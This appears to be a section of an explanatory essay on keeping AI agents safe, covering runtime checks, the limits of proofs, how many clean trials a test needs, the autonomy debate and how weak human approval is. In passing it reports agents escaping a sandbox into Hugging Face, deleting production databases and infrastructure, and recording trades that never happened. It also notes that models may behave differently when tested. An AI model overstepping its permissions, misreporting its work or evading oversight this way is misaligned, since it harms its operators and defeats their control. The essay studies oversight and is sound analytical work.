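*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) gives an example with two controllers. An energy controller plans to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency channels a site uses, because traffic is low. A check confirms that the remaining capacity is enough. Before the command takes effect, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The approval is then out of date, even though neither controller has made a mistake.

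They propose that each decision carry the assumptions behind its approval, and that software recheck them just before execution. If an assumption no longer holds, the software can modify, delay or reject the command. In the example, the software reduces the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off. AllPath similarly refuses a change if the strategy file has been edited in the meantime.

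A runtime check can guarantee limits on single actions, for example that no command switches off more than one carrier. The guarantee holds however the controller reached its decision, as long as every command passes through the check. The Simplex architecture, an older design for safety-critical machines, goes further by pairing a complex controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

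Actions that are each within limits can still break a limit together. Suppose a site has five carriers and needs four, and two controllers each ask to switch off one at the same time. Either request alone would leave four, so two separate checks approve both, and the site is left with three. A single check that handled the requests in turn would refuse the second. This works only if every command passes through that check and someone has specified the limit on the shared resource.

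Many harmful combinations have no such limit, and looking for them takes time. With 100 controllers, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to compare. Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only controllers that depend on the same resources. The software then needs a list of what each decision depends on, and they acknowledge that these lists may be incomplete, especially for language models. Their design is still a proposal, and they have not measured whether its checks would finish in time. A telecom operator at least has a single network where it can install the checks, unlike anyone on the open internet.

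### What a proof can cover

Ideally, operators would know before deployment that an agent will never do certain things. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far this is possible. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

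The reason is that such a procedure would solve a problem known to be unsolvable. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain database, it could also tell whether any program finishes. For any program *P*, we can write a new one that first runs *P* in isolation, where it can't touch the database, and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database exactly when *P* finishes, so checking the new program would reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

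The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs, and engineers can write programs that are easy to prove things about. AllPath's cap on order value compares two numbers, so a few lines of reasoning can show that no order above the cap gets through. On a larger scale, engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A checker can also refuse every program it can't prove safe, although it will then refuse some safe ones.

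A language model alone is a restricted system too, since it computes each word in a limited number of steps. Testing every input is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of just 1,000 fragments. If the agent can also write and run its own code, Rice's theorem applies again, because that code could be any program.

Deciding what to prove is often harder than finding the proof, and better tools for finding proofs would not settle which rule is right. A proof that AllPath enforces its written rules would still have succeeded while the position limit was 12 instead of 0.12. On an open network, even a plain rule such as "never enter a system without permission" requires knowing who owns each system and what they allow. The German wiki let any visitor edit, so a rule against entering protected systems would have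 allowed all 18,000 of the agents' posts. "Write nothing to the internet" is easier to state and enforce, but an agent that follows it cannot book a hotel room.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the agent's environment. Anthropic's security exercises were based on the assumption that the machines had no internet access. This turned out to be false, so any proof that relied on it would have been worthless.

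### How many clean trials are enough

Testing avoids the need for a proof, but the tester still has to recognise a failure. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester then needs about 470,000 trials.

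An agent has to be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, it would get through 300,000 trials without a failure 5% of the time. At 1 in a million, it would pass about 74% of the time.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 actions may be too high. A company running 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day would have about one failure a day. To show that failures happen less than once a year, it would need about 110 million trials without a failure.

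The trials also have to be independent. A tester might collect 300,000 actions from 3,000 runs of 100 actions each. If an agent that misreads its instructions gets the whole run wrong, each run is one independent trial, and 3,000 runs without an error show only that fewer than about 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong.

A company could instead count failures in actual use, since 1,000 agents would produce 300,000 actions in three days. But those failures would have real consequences, and someone would have to notice them. AllPath's five non-existent trades looked like successes until Zhang read the records.

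The calculation applies only to the agent and conditions in the test. If the company switches to a new model, it has to start the trials again, because the old ones put no bound on the new model's failure rate. A change in the environment can also invalidate the bound. If 1% of tasks are now of a new kind and the agent fails 1% of those, these tasks alone produce a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the bound established by the tests. On a live network, other agents also change their behaviour in response to the agent, and attackers look for inputs that cause failures. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave differently during the trials.

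### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers conclude that developers should limit autonomy itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

They distinguish five levels of autonomy. The lowest is a model whose output does not affect what a program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. Below the top level, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block contact with third parties. At the top level, the agent can create routes that its developers did not foresee. An agent can act without approval for each action and still not be fully autonomous in this sense. AllPath's automatic changes took effect without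 approval, but fixed code limited what they could alter, so AllPath would not count as fully autonomous.

Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that many risks grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They also write that agents become more helpful as autonomy increases, so their conclusion depends on partly autonomous agents providing most of that help. They did not measure whether such agents do, and they drew their evidence from product descriptions and earlier research, not failure rates. The Hugging Face intrusion was a later example of the danger they described, because the agents found routes out of their sandbox that OpenAI had not anticipated.

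In 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This supports keeping people involved, but those people had a second source of evidence, which someone who sees only an agent's request lacks.

One reply is that limited permissions are enough. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that websites should admit agents that act for a user. They accept that the dangers are real, but defend only agents that have verified credentials, stay within what the user has delegated, and have a duty to act in the user's interest. Such an agent might not be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for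 AI Agents* similarly treats autonomy as a design choice, which lets a developer give a very capable agent little freedom.

Narrower permissions would have prevented several of the earlier accidents. Replit's agent could not have deleted the production database if its permissions had covered only a development copy. But they would not have helped with Grigorev's agent, which needed permission to delete infrastructure and deleted the wrong infrastructure. Like the limits on telecom controllers, permissions restrict what each agent does but not what many agents do together.

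### How reliable is human approval?

Another reply is that human approval adds less safety than it seems to. The strongest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

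Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The announcement also does not report how often the automatic check blocks harmless commands. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%. Adding this kind of human review to the automatic check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

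People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. The figure falls to 32% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome.

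For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. The model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them.

The third group set rules in advance, a form of limited permission, and let through even more, about 60%. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Limited permissions therefore protect people only if someone is willing to set firm limits. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group.

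Approval requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

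Two of the researchers who argued against full autonomy now accept that human oversight often fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. Anthropic responds by automating the review, but these researchers want to redesign it with deliberate pauses, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation of reviewers. They argue that people must supervise agents during operation because no test can list every possible sequence of actions.

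Reviewing every action is rarely affordable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says keeping a person in the loop is often impractical. At ten seconds per action, the company with 1,000 agents would need about 35 full-time reviewers to check its 100,000 actions a day. If they caught failures at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one in seven.

A common compromise is to ask people only about the most consequential actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft recommends asking about actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. Anthropic still advises its users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual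 requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Sending reviewers fewer approval requests would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to include something the reviewer can check, such as the list of planned deletions that could have warned Grigorev.
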